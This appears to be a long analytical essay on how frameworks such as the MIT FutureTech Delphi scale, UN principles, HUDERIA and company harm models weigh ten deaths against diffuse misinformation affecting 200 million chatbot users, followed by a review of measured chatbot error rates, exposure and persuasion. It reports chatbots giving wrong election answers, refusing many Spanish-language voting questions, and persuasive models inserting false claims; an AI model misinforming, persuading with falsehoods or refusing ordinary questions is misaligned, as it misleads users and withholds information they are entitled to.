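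The jump arose because Saeri and colleagues raised the bottom of level 5 from $10 billion to $100 billion. The pilot testers thought the original figure was too low, and some risks were already causing more damage than that every year. Saeri and colleagues left the top of level 4 at $10 billion, and they acknowledge that a loss of $50 billion now fits neither level. The change multiplied by ten the dollar loss that marks the same threshold as a million deaths, though nobody was trying to revise the value of a life.

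All the boundary rates are far below the value of around $10 million or more that American regulators place on preventing one death. By that standard, the scale overrates financial losses relative to deaths, and it does the same for any diffuse harm expressed in money.

### Case A and Case B on the scale

Case A, with its ten deaths, is at level 3.

Case B is harder to place because none of the ten columns covers the accuracy of people's beliefs. In the democratic norms column, the closest anchors are limited misinformation at level 1 and widespread misinformation campaigns at level 2, although nobody in Case B is running a campaign. In the toxic or malicious content column, the closest anchor is harmful misinformation affecting thousands, also at level 2. Case B affects 200 million people, but that doesn't raise its level, because the higher levels in this column are for different kinds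 of content, such as incitement and coordinated attacks. Case B is therefore at level 1 or 2, below the ten deaths.

Severity in the privacy column instead rises with the number of people affected, and a breach involving more than a million people is at level 4. If the same chatbot had leaked identifying details about each of its 200 million users, a rater could rate the leak as more severe than Case A, even if most users never noticed.

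Expressing the harm in Case B in money also changes its rating. Level 3 starts at $1 million, level 4 at $100 million and level 5 at $100 billion. Divided among 200 million users, those thresholds are half a cent, 50 cents and $500 per user. So if a year of slightly worse information cost the average user a dollar, Case B would be at level 4, while the ten deaths would still be at level 3.

These sums also give a first break-even value, the loss per person at which Case B is as bad as Case A. At the level 3 rate of $1 million per death, ten deaths equal $10 million, or 5 cents per user.

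But the financial column is for "direct financial loss", and it is doubtful whether Case B belongs there. Someone who pays a penalty because a chatbot gave the wrong tax deadline has lost money directly, while someone with a slightly mistaken idea of how much the government spends on pensions has not, even if he would have paid a dollar to be better informed. A strict rater would leave Case B at level 1 or 2 and a lenient one could put it at level 4, even if they agreed completely about what had happened to the users.

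The period also affects the severity level, because the experts were rating harm over five years. If Case A happened every year, the total would be 50 deaths, which is still level 3. If Case B cost each user only 10 cents a year, the total would reach $100 million after five years, which is enough for level 4.

### The highest-level rule

Many risks cause several kinds of harm. For these, experts had to use the highest level that any of the harms reached, according to a note published with the scale by MIT FutureTech, the research group at the centre of the study.

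When a scale rates an accident by its most severe harm, the accident's other harms don't affect the rating. Suppose one accident kills 90 people, causes $90 million in financial losses and destroys $90 million of property. Each harm is at level 3, so the accident is rated level 3. A second accident that causes only a $110 million financial loss is rated level 4. At the scale's rate of $1 million per death, the first accident is equivalent to a $270 million loss, yet it gets the lower rating.

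The rule is a particular problem for diffuse epistemic harm, which may do a little damage in many areas. People with less accurate beliefs could make slightly worse decisions about their health, their savings and their votes. If each effect were rated level 2, the total would also be rated level 2, however many areas were involved.

The rule is still reasonable because the columns overlap, and adding them up would count some damage twice. A nationwide disinformation campaign, for example, could appear under both malicious content and democratic norms. The rule also keeps the task manageable for people who have to rate many risks, and it can favour a diffuse harm, which needs a high rating in only one column.

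An expert's rating depends heavily on which column of the severity scale they have in mind, and the written comments that Saeri and colleagues published show experts using different ones. One expert who rated disinformation chose democratic norms as the most relevant column. Another, who rated false information, considered fraud and put scam losses at about $10 billion a year in Australia alone, and global losses well above "the catastrophic $20B level", which seems to be the $100 billion threshold divided over five years. Saeri and colleagues suspect that some experts may have focused on one type of harm, perhaps financial loss because it was easy to quantify.

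### How the experts rated epistemic risks

The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. It ran three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them. The experts were specialists in AI risk with no proven record as forecasters, and Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried about AI than their peers.

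Experts rated severity only for risks they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among the five levels according to how likely they thought each level of harm was by 2030. They did this for a "business as usual" scenario and again for one in which governments and companies made cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

False or misleading information ranked fifth of the 24 risks under business as usual, with a mean severity of 3.44 out of 5. The four risks above it scored only slightly higher, with dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks all at 3.49, and the centralisation of power at 3.47. Experts gave false information a 12.8% chance of causing a catastrophe (95% confidence interval 8.9% to 18.1%).

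That position is surprisingly high for a risk that sounds like Case B, which is only at level 1 or 2. One reason is that the experts considered all AI systems over five years, whereas Case B involves one chatbot in one year. Another is that the definition mentioned the physical, emotional and material harm that people can suffer when they act on false beliefs. The Florida pastor's embolism would count if his allegations about ChatGPT are correct. The score of 3.44 therefore combines diffuse and concentrated harm, and nobody can tell how much of it reflects the inaccurate beliefs themselves.

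Another of the 24 risks, "loss of consensus reality", is closer to diffuse epistemic harm. In this risk, personalised misinformation leaves people without a shared view of the facts, which weakens social cohesion and politics. It was not among the five most severe risks, so its mean severity was at most 3.44. But when Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts to choose the three risks that concerned them most, 21.6% included it. The same share chose dangerous capabilities, and only three risks were chosen more often: weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), the centralisation of power (23.5%), and disinformation and influence (22.1%).

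The gap between the two questions is larger for overreliance on AI, which ranked eighth among the experts' concerns but twentieth for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside an expert's own field may have seemed more prominent, or that the experts may have cared about things the severity scale does not fully capture. The results can't distinguish between these explanations, because everyone answered the question about concerns but only self-declared specialists rated the severity of each risk.

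The comments also show how differently experts interpreted the task. One thought that loss of consensus reality might need a level above catastrophic, and cited the war in Ukraine, trade wars and deaths caused by disagreements over Covid. Those events had many causes, so AI can be responsible for only part of the harm. Another doubted that AI misinformation would have as much effect as people expect, since the public already gets misinformation from sources such as television news. A third, commenting on a different risk, asked whether to count all of the harm or only the difference from a world without AI. That choice can decide the rating for diffuse epistemic harm, because people already held many false beliefs before chatbots existed.

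Saeri and colleagues add that the thresholds may be easier to imagine for security threats than for gradual social and economic changes. This probably lowers the ratings of gradual harms, although the study did not measure this effect.

### Averaging the levels

MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* calculates mean scores by multiplying each severity level by its probability and adding the results. A risk with equal chances of level 2 and level 4 scores 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 3. This method also assumes that the levels are equally spaced, so going from level 4 to level 5 counts as the same increase in severity as going from level 1 to level 2.

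The anchors give no reason to think the levels are equally spaced. *AI Harmonics* recommends ordinal scales for AI harms, partly because the distance between psychological, financial and physical harm may not be measurable. Ordinal scales put the levels in order without assuming anything about the distances between them. An average depends on those distances, so renumbering the levels 1, 2, 3, 10 and 100 would keep their order but might change how the averages rank the risks.

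Averaging severity scores can badly misrank risks even when deaths are the only harm. Suppose one risk is certain to kill 99 people, which scores 3. Another has a 30% chance of killing 2 million people (a score of 5) and a 70% chance of harming nobody (a score of 1), so its average score is 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.2. The first risk scores higher, even though its expected death toll is 99 and the second's is 600,000.

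In the study, dangerous capabilities scored only 0.05 more than false information, but experts gave them a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, compared with 12.8% for false information. If a catastrophe means at least a million deaths, the difference of 8.7 percentage points amounts to at least 87,000 expected deaths. Equal spacing of severity levels favours risks with likely but moderate harms, so false information probably ranks higher than it would if level 5 were weighted in proportion to its death toll.

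### Risk matrices

Many organisations use a simpler tool, the risk matrix, which is a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other. Each cell has a rating such as low, medium or high. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, proved that such a grid can rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

A grid that rates risks by likelihood and severity can give a higher rating to a risk with fewer expected deaths. Suppose a grid has four cells, with a chance below 50% counted as "unlikely" and a toll below 50 deaths as "mild". It rates risks low if they are both unlikely and mild, medium if they are only one of these, and high if they are neither. A 45% chance of 30 deaths is rated low, with 13.5 expected deaths, while a 65% chance of 10 deaths is rated medium, with 6.5. Changing the labels would not help, because a likely, mild risk can't sensibly have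 a lower rating than an unlikely, mild one. Narrower bands make the errors smaller, but the ranges of expected deaths in neighbouring cells still overlap.

The errors are worst when the more severe risks are less likely. Suppose that the percentage chance of each risk is 75 minus the number of deaths, as in the two examples above. Every risk with between 25 and 50 deaths is then rated low but has more than 12.5 expected deaths, while every risk outside that range is rated medium but has fewer. A manager who followed the matrix would always deal with the smaller risk first, which is worse than choosing at random.

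Among AI risks, minor harms are often more likely than severe ones. Small errors in chatbot answers are almost certain, while an attack that kills thousands is much less likely. Saeri and colleagues let experts spread their points over several severity levels, which keeps some of the information that a single cell in a risk matrix would lose.

Cox's proof also assumes that harms have a true severity, measured in one unit, that the matrix can be checked against. This assumption holds when deaths are the only harm. For Case A and Case B, likelihood is not in dispute and there is no agreed unit, so even a perfectly designed matrix would need an exchange rate between the two harms from another source.

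### Setting the rate openly

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) do not recommend a standard severity scale, and want specialists from several disciplines to combine existing methods. They still judge severity when they write that AI misinformation is already undermining social trust but is "(arguably) not yet at an intolerable level". This places misinformation below some threshold that other harms could also reach.

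*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) defines six Harm Severity Levels by number of deaths, using a formula to set the upper limit of each level. It then converts these death tolls into equivalent amounts of other kinds of harm. The levels are part of a method adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aerospace, in which assessors trace how a failure could lead to damage and estimate the likelihood and severity of each path. Because AI has little historical data, the paper has assessors use broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record their assumptions.

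This makes the exchange rate a deliberate choice that others can examine and dispute. In the Delphi study, by contrast, the rate changed tenfold as a side effect of adjusting one financial threshold. But a formula for spacing the levels doesn't determine the rate. In one example, Wisakanto and colleagues group the Iraq War with Brexit. The war killed well over 100,000 people, while the costs of Brexit have been mainly economic and political. An assessor might accept the pairing as a comparison of political disruption, but if the scale is built from deaths, putting both events at the same level also means accepting that Brexit was as bad as a very large number of deaths.

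## Does counting the people affected correct the ratings?

Case B rated level 1 or 2 on the Delphi survey's severity scale, partly because the columns closest to it gave little weight to the number of people affected. One remedy is to score gravity, meaning how bad the harm is for each person, separately from how many people it affects. Human rights assessors have done this for years, and some AI frameworks have adopted their approach.

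### The United Nations test

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights are 31 non-binding principles that the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under them, companies should judge the severity of a human rights impact by its scale, its scope and its "irremediable character". Scale means the gravity of the impact, and scope means the number of people it affects now or later. An impact is irremediable to the extent that nothing, including compensation, can return the victims to a position at least equivalent to the one they were in before.

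According to the United Nations' *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), a guide to the principles, a company can reasonably consider an impact severe even if it has only one of the three characteristics. A shorter definition, *Severe Human Rights Impact*, likewise requires "one or more". Case A is severe because death is both grave and irreversible. Case B could be severe solely because it affects 200 million people.

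Case B first has to count as a human rights impact, which the United Nations defines as an action that removes or reduces a person's ability to enjoy a human right. The closest candidate is the right to freedom of opinion and expression, which includes receiving information. A lawyer might object that a user who gets a slightly wrong answer is still free to look elsewhere, but the guide also includes some very diffuse harms. In one of its examples, a company is accused of contributing to an adverse impact because it markets sugary food and drink to children, which affects obesity, even though nobody could trace one child's weight to one advertisement.

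The test is less useful for ranking. Under Principle 24, a company that cannot deal with everything at once should start with the most severe impacts, or with those that delay would make impossible to remedy. The United Nations gives no weights for the three factors, and treats severity as relative to the company's other impacts. A manager facing both cases would have two severe impacts and little help in choosing between them. Deaths cannot be reversed, which favours preventing more of them first. But delay could also make Case B harder to repair, if later models train on the errors as Wachter and colleagues fear. The principle only sets the order of work, so the company must still deal with whichever problem comes second.

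The guide also gives severity priority over probability, so that a company can't neglect a severe impact merely because it is unlikely. This protects well against rare disasters but does less for diffuse harms, which often deserve attention mainly because they are almost certain to happen.

### The Alan Turing Institute's formula

In *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework*, Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021) turned the UN factors into a calculation. They work at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, and wrote the proposal for the Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights organisation separate from the EU.

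A project team first estimates how many people its system will affect. It then considers a list of possible harms and gives each a likelihood score, from 1 for unlikely to 4 for very likely. Each harm also has a gravity score:

| Score | Gravity | Examples from the descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Catastrophic | Loss of life, irreversible injury, catastrophic harm to democratic society or its preconditions |
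| 3 | Critical | Significant and enduring damage to dignity, autonomy, communal life or democratic society |
| 2 | Serious | Temporary damage to the same things, or harm to the "information and communication environment" |
| 1 | Moderate or minor | No significant, enduring or temporary damage to any of them |

The number of people adds between half a point and two points:

| People affected | Score |
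|---|---|
| 1 to 10,000 | 0.5 |
| 10,001 to 100,000 | 1 |
| 100,001 to 1,000,000 | 1.5 |
| Over 1,000,000 | 2 |

The formula has two steps:

Severity = gravity + number of people

Risk index = severity + likelihood

The index runs from 2.5 to 10. A score of 5 or less is low risk, 5.5 to 6 is moderate, 6.5 to 7.5 is high, and 8 or more is very high.

Leslie and colleagues deliberately gave the number of people half the weight of gravity and likelihood, calling it a "crucial but supplementary" part of the score. They add the scores instead of multiplying them because the categories are roughly logarithmic. For example, each band for the number of people has an upper limit ten times the previous one. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original quantities, so a sum of such scores can represent the product of gravity and the number of people.

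This implies an exchange rate between the number of people affected and the gravity of the harm. Ten times as many people adds half a point and one level of gravity adds a whole point, so a hundred times as many people offsets a drop of one level. At that rate, a catastrophic harm to one person equals a serious harm to 10,000 people or a minor harm to a million. Case B has 20 million users for every death in Case A, so it should rank higher even if each user's loss is minor.

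### Scoring the two cases

Counting the people affected doesn't correct the ratings, because Case A still rates as more severe than Case B. Case A scores 4 for gravity and 0.5 for its ten victims, for a severity of 4.5. If Case B harms the information environment, it scores 2 for gravity and 2 for numbers, for a severity of 4. If Case B is only 200 million separate, trivial losses to users, its gravity falls to 1 and its severity to 3.

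Both harms have already happened, so each gets the maximum of 4 for likelihood. Case A's risk index is 8.5, and Case B's is 7 or 8. If Case B's is 8, both are "very high" risks.

The formula departs from its own exchange rate because the number bands stop too early at both ends. The top band begins just above a million, so 200 million users score the same as 1,000,001. If the bands continued upwards in tenfold steps, Case B would score 3 for numbers. With a gravity of 2, its severity would be 5, above Case A's 4.5.

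At the other end, ten deaths score the same as 10,000. If the bands also continued downwards in tenfold steps, ten people would score −1, and Case A's severity would fall to 3. Case B's severity would be 4 even with a gravity of 1, so it would rank higher. Under the current bands, the widest harm gains only 1.5 points over the narrowest, enough to make up for one level of gravity but not two.

Another problem is that, at the first stage, Leslie and colleagues count everyone the whole system would affect, directly or indirectly, if the project grew as well as it could, not just those who suffer a particular harm. In their worked example, all five harms, from loss of life to humiliation, have the same score for numbers. The chatbot has 200 million users, so the ten deaths would also score 2, and Case A's severity would rise to 6 against Case B's 4. Counting people gives Case B no advantage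 if both cases get the same count. Leslie and colleagues ask the team to check at a later stage whether the number fits each harm, which should bring Case A's count back to ten.

Gravity is also uncertain, because the first stage uses the worst case a harm could lead to. The worked example includes damage to people's ability to make "free, independent, and well-informed decisions" and gives it a gravity of 3. If a team put Case B under that heading, its severity would be 5 and it would rank above Case A. A gravity of 3 seems high for a change in belief that no user notices, but the heading is a fairly natural fit for Case B.

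The gravity levels also partly depend on the number of people affected. The top level includes damage to the welfare of "entire groups or communities", which cannot happen to one person, so the breadth of such a harm counts toward both its gravity score and its number score. This partly offsets the cap at a million, but only if the assessor already believes that the damage extends beyond individual users.

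Leslie and colleagues intend the index only as a provisional guide to how much consultation and risk management a project needs. They reject the idea that human rights risks can be reduced to a quantified cost-benefit analysis, and the fuller assessment that follows uses no formula. In that assessment, the project team and the people affected discuss how grave each harm is, how many people it reaches and how far it can be repaired. They also consider cumulative effects, such as the combined effect of many similar customer-service chatbots on employment.

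The fuller assessment suits Case B better because it allows for damage that no single system causes alone. Its four grades of remediability also distinguish loss of social trust from "lack of understanding", both of which can be called epistemic harm. Death is in the worst grade. Loss of social trust is in the next, among harms that people can overcome only with serious difficulty and lasting effects. "Lack of understanding" is one grade less severe. The harm in Case B might therefore be quite repairable if it consists of mistaken beliefs, but much less so if it also includes damaged trust.

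One recommendation by Leslie and colleagues takes breadth into account regardless of how grave the harm is. They recommend an oversight board and a complete human rights impact assessment if a system could affect more than 100,000 people for ten years or more and at least one of the listed harms is possible. Case B lasts only a year as described, but a chatbot that people use for a decade could meet this condition without causing any grave injury.

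### What the Council of Europe adopted

The proposal became HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method for assessing the effects of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) keeps probability and the UN's three components of severity, but drops the gravity scores, the number bands and the formula. It is non-binding guidance, and public authorities or project teams may choose a quantitative, qualitative or mixed method.

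This removes the cap at a million and any fixed exchange rate. The Council of Europe suggests that a method for combining the factors may take account of human rights harms with "low scope and high gravity" and those with "high scope and low gravity", which almost exactly describe Case A and Case B. For democracy and the rule of law, it mentions wide and long-lasting effects on people, institutions and society. But it gives no weights, so two teams could both follow the guidance and disagree about whether Case A or Case B ranks first.

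HUDERIA is more helpful in recognising the harm in the first place. It describes democracy as depending partly on "access to accurate and trustworthy information", political pluralism, independent media and fair participation in public debate. Its examples of AI risks include misinformation that results from deploying a system, at local, national or global level. This misinformation counts even if nobody intended it, unlike harmful manipulation under the EU's Code of Practice.

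The earlier proposal is more specific about how the damage might occur. Leslie and colleagues ask whether a system could spread misinformation on a mass scale, reduce the plurality of information, or obstruct the flow of valid information that people need to take part in democracy. The question about plurality would cover the crowding out of minority accounts that Wachter and colleagues describe.

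### Platform law and company frameworks

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 makes part of this exercise compulsory for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess several kinds of systemic risk at least once a year, including actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and elections. This duty depends on the number of users and doesn't require proof that a particular person was harmed. A chatbot is covered only if it counts as one of these services.

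The Act requires companies to consider severity and probability. Its preamble suggests asking whether an effect could reach a large number of people, whether it might be irreversible, and how hard it would be to restore the earlier situation. The UN's factors are the same, plus gravity. The Act sets no formula for combining the factors, so a company can report a high risk to civic discourse without having to decide how many injuries to individual users would be equally bad.

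Microsoft's harms modelling guidance for people who design and build technology uses four factors: severity, scale, probability and frequency. "Scale" here means breadth across a population, whereas in the UN principles it means gravity. The guidance lists the erosion of social and democratic structures as a type of harm, with misinformation as one example, so a team using it would at least have a place to record Case B.

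Frequency measures how often a person experiences the harm. It could raise the rating of Case B, because someone who consults a chatbot every day may encounter many small errors in a year. Frequency adds missing information if the severity score covers only one wrong answer. But Case B is defined as the user's total loss of accuracy over the year, so if severity is scored on that total, adding frequency counts the same loss twice.

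Anthropic's 2025 framework for understanding AI harms covers physical, psychological, economic and societal effects, and effects on individual autonomy. The societal category includes effects on communities, institutions and shared systems. Within each category, Anthropic considers factors such as likelihood, scale, duration and the populations affected. Case B could fall under either the societal or the autonomy category. The framework is much broader than the list of catastrophic risks in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

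Anthropic's 2026 constitution describes how its Claude models should behave. When a request might cause harm, Anthropic wants the model to weigh factors including how severe and reversible the harm would be and how many people it would affect. The constitution also covers damage to the social structures that support public discussion and self-government, and treats the weakening of people's ability to think for themselves as a separate danger. It leaves the balance between severity and the number of people affected to judgement.

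This kind of judgement works best when a single request carries a visible risk. In Case B, each reply does almost no harm, so assessing the replies one at a time would give little reason to change any of them. The combined harm becomes visible only when someone considers the policy behind all the replies.

### Three ways to combine gravity and numbers

Most of these frameworks list the same factors but give no rule for combining them. An assessor could add the scores for gravity and number of people affected, multiply them, or compare gravity first and use the number of people only to break ties. These rules can give different answers even when everyone agrees on the scores.

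The table applies all three rules to the scores from Leslie and colleagues, though only the first rule is theirs. It counts only the ten victims in Case A and includes three possible gravity levels for Case B.

| Rule | Case A | Case B, minor | Case B, serious | Case B, critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the scores | 4.5 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Multiply the scores | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Gravity first | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

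If Case B is a serious harm, adding puts Case A first and multiplying puts Case B first, even though the deaths and the beliefs are the same. If Case B is minor, multiplying gives a tie. Ranking by gravity first puts Case A ahead in every column.

Multiplying the scores is hard to defend because the result depends on the arbitrary numbers assigned to the bands. Suppose the bands for the number of people affected scored 2, 2.5, 3 and 3.5 instead of 0.5 to 2. Their order and spacing would be the same, but Case A would score 4 × 2 = 8 and Case B, if rated serious, would score 2 × 3.5 = 7, so Case A would rank first again. Adding the scores avoids this problem, since raising every band's score by 1.5 raises both totals equally. The result still depends on the spacing of the scores and on where the bands stop.

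Multiplication makes more sense with actual quantities. If total harm is the number of people multiplied by the loss to each, Case B is as harmful as Case A when each user loses one twenty-millionth as much as a person loses by dying. At the American regulators' figure of about $10 million per death, that is 50 cents per user. The total has no cap, so every additional user increases it. It is difficult, however, to find a unit that measures both a death and a slightly less accurate belief, and to justify adding the small losses together at all.

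The gravity-first rule avoids both difficulties, because an assessor only has to decide that death is worse than a small loss of accuracy, which hardly anyone would dispute. But the rule also ranks one death above a minor loss to every other person alive, though some philosophers defend rankings of this kind. The choice of gravity level can also decide the ranking. If a team rated Case B's harm to the preconditions of democracy as catastrophic, both cases would have a gravity of 4, and the tie-break on numbers would put Case B first. If the team rated it as critical, Case A would come first however many people used the chatbot.

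## How large are AI's diffuse epistemic harms, as far as anyone has measured?

The ranking of Case B has depended throughout on how much accuracy each user loses, and so far that has been an assumption. Researchers now have data on chatbots' mistakes and on their influence, but different studies measure different things, and it is easy to take a figure for one as a figure for another. Four quantities matter:

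- The error rate is the share of a chatbot's answers that are wrong or misleading.
- Exposure is how many people read those answers, and how often.
- Change in belief is how far the readers' views move as a result.
- Resulting harm is whatever then goes wrong for the readers or for anyone else.

The damage a chatbot's errors do depends on how often it is wrong, how many people ask it the questions it gets wrong, and how many of them believe the answers. A chatbot that is rarely wrong but trusted by hundreds of millions of people could do more damage than one that is often wrong but seldom used or believed. Each of these quantities also needs a baseline, because people who don't ask a chatbot will turn to search engines, newspapers or relatives, and these sources make mistakes too.

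### Error rates

In a test coordinated by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers (EBU, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content*, 2025).

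That figure is a poor guide to how often a reader would be misinformed, because it includes serious sourcing problems, which affected 31% of the answers. A reader can still learn something true from an answer that credits the wrong newspaper. Major accuracy problems, such as invented details and outdated information, affected 20%. Gemini also raised the average, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, largely because of its sourcing. The products were already improving. The share of answers to BBC-related questions with significant issues fell from 51% in an earlier BBC test to 37% in the EBU's, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals.

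Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, a nonprofit called Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a much larger test. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reported on 151,872 answers from seven AI products. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so the wording was close to what voters type. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, but only 5.9% could have misled a voter into, say, missing a deadline or turning up on the wrong day. Across all questions, including those about candidates, 5.1% of answers had a clear factual error, and 10.9% had either a clear error or a misleading claim. The measured error rate therefore ranges from about one in twenty to one in seven, depending on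 which questions and faults one counts.

Error rates also differed widely between products. About a third of Claude's answers on how to vote were outdated or wrong, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the website (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). If testers ask each product the same number of questions, an average over products gives a little-used product as much weight as a popular one. If most voters ask ChatGPT, the rate they encounter is closer to one in ten than to one in seven.

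A refusal can leave someone uninformed without counting as an error. Gardner found that 32% of Spanish-language voting questions got a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

Smaller studies give some idea of what the remaining mistakes look like. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, found that the chatbots answered many of the questions reliably and that none repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive ones. But the chatbots presented old figures as current and rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. States United's *AI and Elections* found that ChatGPT and Google's AI were becoming more accurate on American voters' questions but still gave incomplete and inconsistent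 answers.

*Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) described chatbots that got their facts right but failed on context and judgement, in ways that could lend conspiracy theories some legitimacy. Wachter and colleagues call such faults careless speech, and a test that checks facts one at a time will miss some of them. Measured error rates could therefore be too low as well as too high.

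Most of these tests have no baseline. In one that does, NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a Kyiv monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots challenged the false claims more often than the search engines did (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). People who ask a chatbot instead of using a search engine may therefore be better informed, though those who ask one instead of telephoning the county election office probably aren't.

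### Exposure

A small but growing share of people say they get their news from chatbots. In the Reuters Institute's annual survey, the share was 7% of online news consumers in 2025 (EBU) and 10% of respondents in 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). The British regulator Ofcom found a higher share, with one in five Britons using AI to access news (Ponsford, *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*, 2026).

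Estimates of the size of these harms depend heavily on what counts as using AI. In the United States, about 10% of people get news from chatbots, but 60% read the AI-written summaries that appear with search results, according to *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) from ISD, a research institute that studies extremism and disinformation. Most people who read the summaries did not set out to consult an AI system. An estimate of exposure that leaves out search summaries could be too low by a factor of six.

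Users could catch some of the errors by opening the sources, but only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*). The true share may be lower, since people tend to overstate such habits.

These surveys count users, but estimating diffuse harm would require knowing how many people saw a particular false claim. That is hard to establish for chatbots because each answer is private and worded differently.

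### Changes in belief

The best evidence on how AI affects beliefs comes from experiments in which a chatbot tries to change someone's mind. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, recruited 76,977 British adults and used 19 language models to argue with them about 707 political issues. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with statements on an issue, before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The effect is the difference between their later ratings and those of a control group that had no such conversation.

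The conversations moved opinion by 9.4 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a system combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would move it by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start. A month after participants had talked with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained. If the same share of the 9.4-point average lasted, 3 to 4 points would remain.

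The models were most persuasive when they filled their messages with factual claims, and this made them less accurate. On average, a model made 5.6 checkable claims per conversation, of which 16% were inaccurate, or about 0.9 false claims. Under the most persuasive conditions it made 22.1, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, or about 6.6 false claims. Participants in those conditions would therefore read about seven times as many false claims, while the persuasive effect was less than twice as large.

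When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to use fabricated information, it became less accurate but not significantly more persuasive, so the falsehoods were probably a by-product. A model could in principle be both persuasive and truthful, though none of the methods they tested for increasing persuasiveness produced one.

Hause Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments before three national elections. More than 2,300 Americans took part two months before the 2024 presidential election. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. The larger effect was about four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in earlier campaigns. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118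 Poles, the chatbots moved voters who opposed their candidate by about 10 points. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that roughly a third of the effect in the American experiment persisted a month later.

Participants who came to see a candidate more favorably seldom changed how they planned to vote. About one participant in 25 in the United States, and one in ten in Canada and Poland, reported a change in voting intention, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*.

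Later work leaves little doubt that AI can persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (June 2026) compared AI with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions, and found that the AI was more persuasive.

Still, none of these effects can be read as the loss per user in Case B, because each model had been instructed to persuade, whereas the chatbot in Case B is just answering questions. Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025) notes that the participants in Lin's experiments knew the AI would try to change their minds. Hackenburg and his colleagues paid their participants, and they doubt that many people would keep up a demanding political conversation with a chatbot in ordinary life.

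The experiments also measured opinions, but an epistemic harm is a loss of accuracy. Someone who changes her view of a housing policy after reading five true statements and one false one may understand the policy better. Chatbots' persuasive power can make beliefs more or less accurate. In another experiment by some of the same researchers, which Waldron also describes, chatbots reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories.

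Average opinion can stay the same while accuracy falls. Suppose a chatbot's errors lead half its users to overestimate the cost of pensions by 10% and the other half to underestimate it by 10%. Every user is wrong, but the average estimate is still right, so a poll that tracks average opinion would not detect the errors.

### Multiplying reach by effect

The most complete attempt to combine exposure with belief change concerns Facebook in early 2021, before the current chatbots existed. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand wanted to know how much vaccine-related content had reduced Americans' willingness to be vaccinated against COVID-19. Their rule was simple:

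Impact = number of views × persuasive effect of each view

MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes randomised experiments in which survey participants read headlines and then said whether they intended to get vaccinated. The researchers tested 130 headlines this way. They used the results, together with crowd ratings and language-processing software, to predict the effect of all 13,206 widely viewed vaccine links from the first three months of the rollout. They then combined each prediction with Facebook's count of the users who had viewed the link.

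Facebook's fact-checkers had flagged some of this content as false. Much more was unflagged but still encouraged doubt about the vaccine. The most-viewed link was a mainstream news story about a doctor who died two weeks after his injection. According to the article, the cause of death was uncertain, but the headline implied the vaccine was to blame, and most people on Facebook see only the headline.

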